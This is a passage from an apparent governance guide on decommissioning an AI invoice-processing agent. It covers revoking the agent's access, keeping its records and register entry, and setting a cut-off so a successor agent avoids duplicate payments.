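The IT manager treats the agent's access like a departing employee's, removing its login, keys, scheduled tasks and connections to other systems, then trying the old login to confirm that it fails. Many companies apparently don't do all of this, since only 19% of organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey were highly confident that they fully retired their agents. Abandoned pilots need the same check, even if the agent never made a payment.

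The company must keep the agent's outputs, version history, exceptions, overrides and acceptance tests for as long as its record-keeping rules require, because they support accounts it has already published. If the vendor stores any of these records, the company should export them before the contract ends and confirm that staff can open them without the vendor's software. The agent's row stays in the register, marked as retired, with the date, the location of the records and the name of the person now responsible for them.

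The handover needs a clear cut-off. For example, the old agent could handle every invoice received before 1 July, and the new agent every invoice received from that date on. The duplicate check also has to include the old agent's payment history. Otherwise, the new agent could pay a June invoice a second time if the supplier resends it in July.
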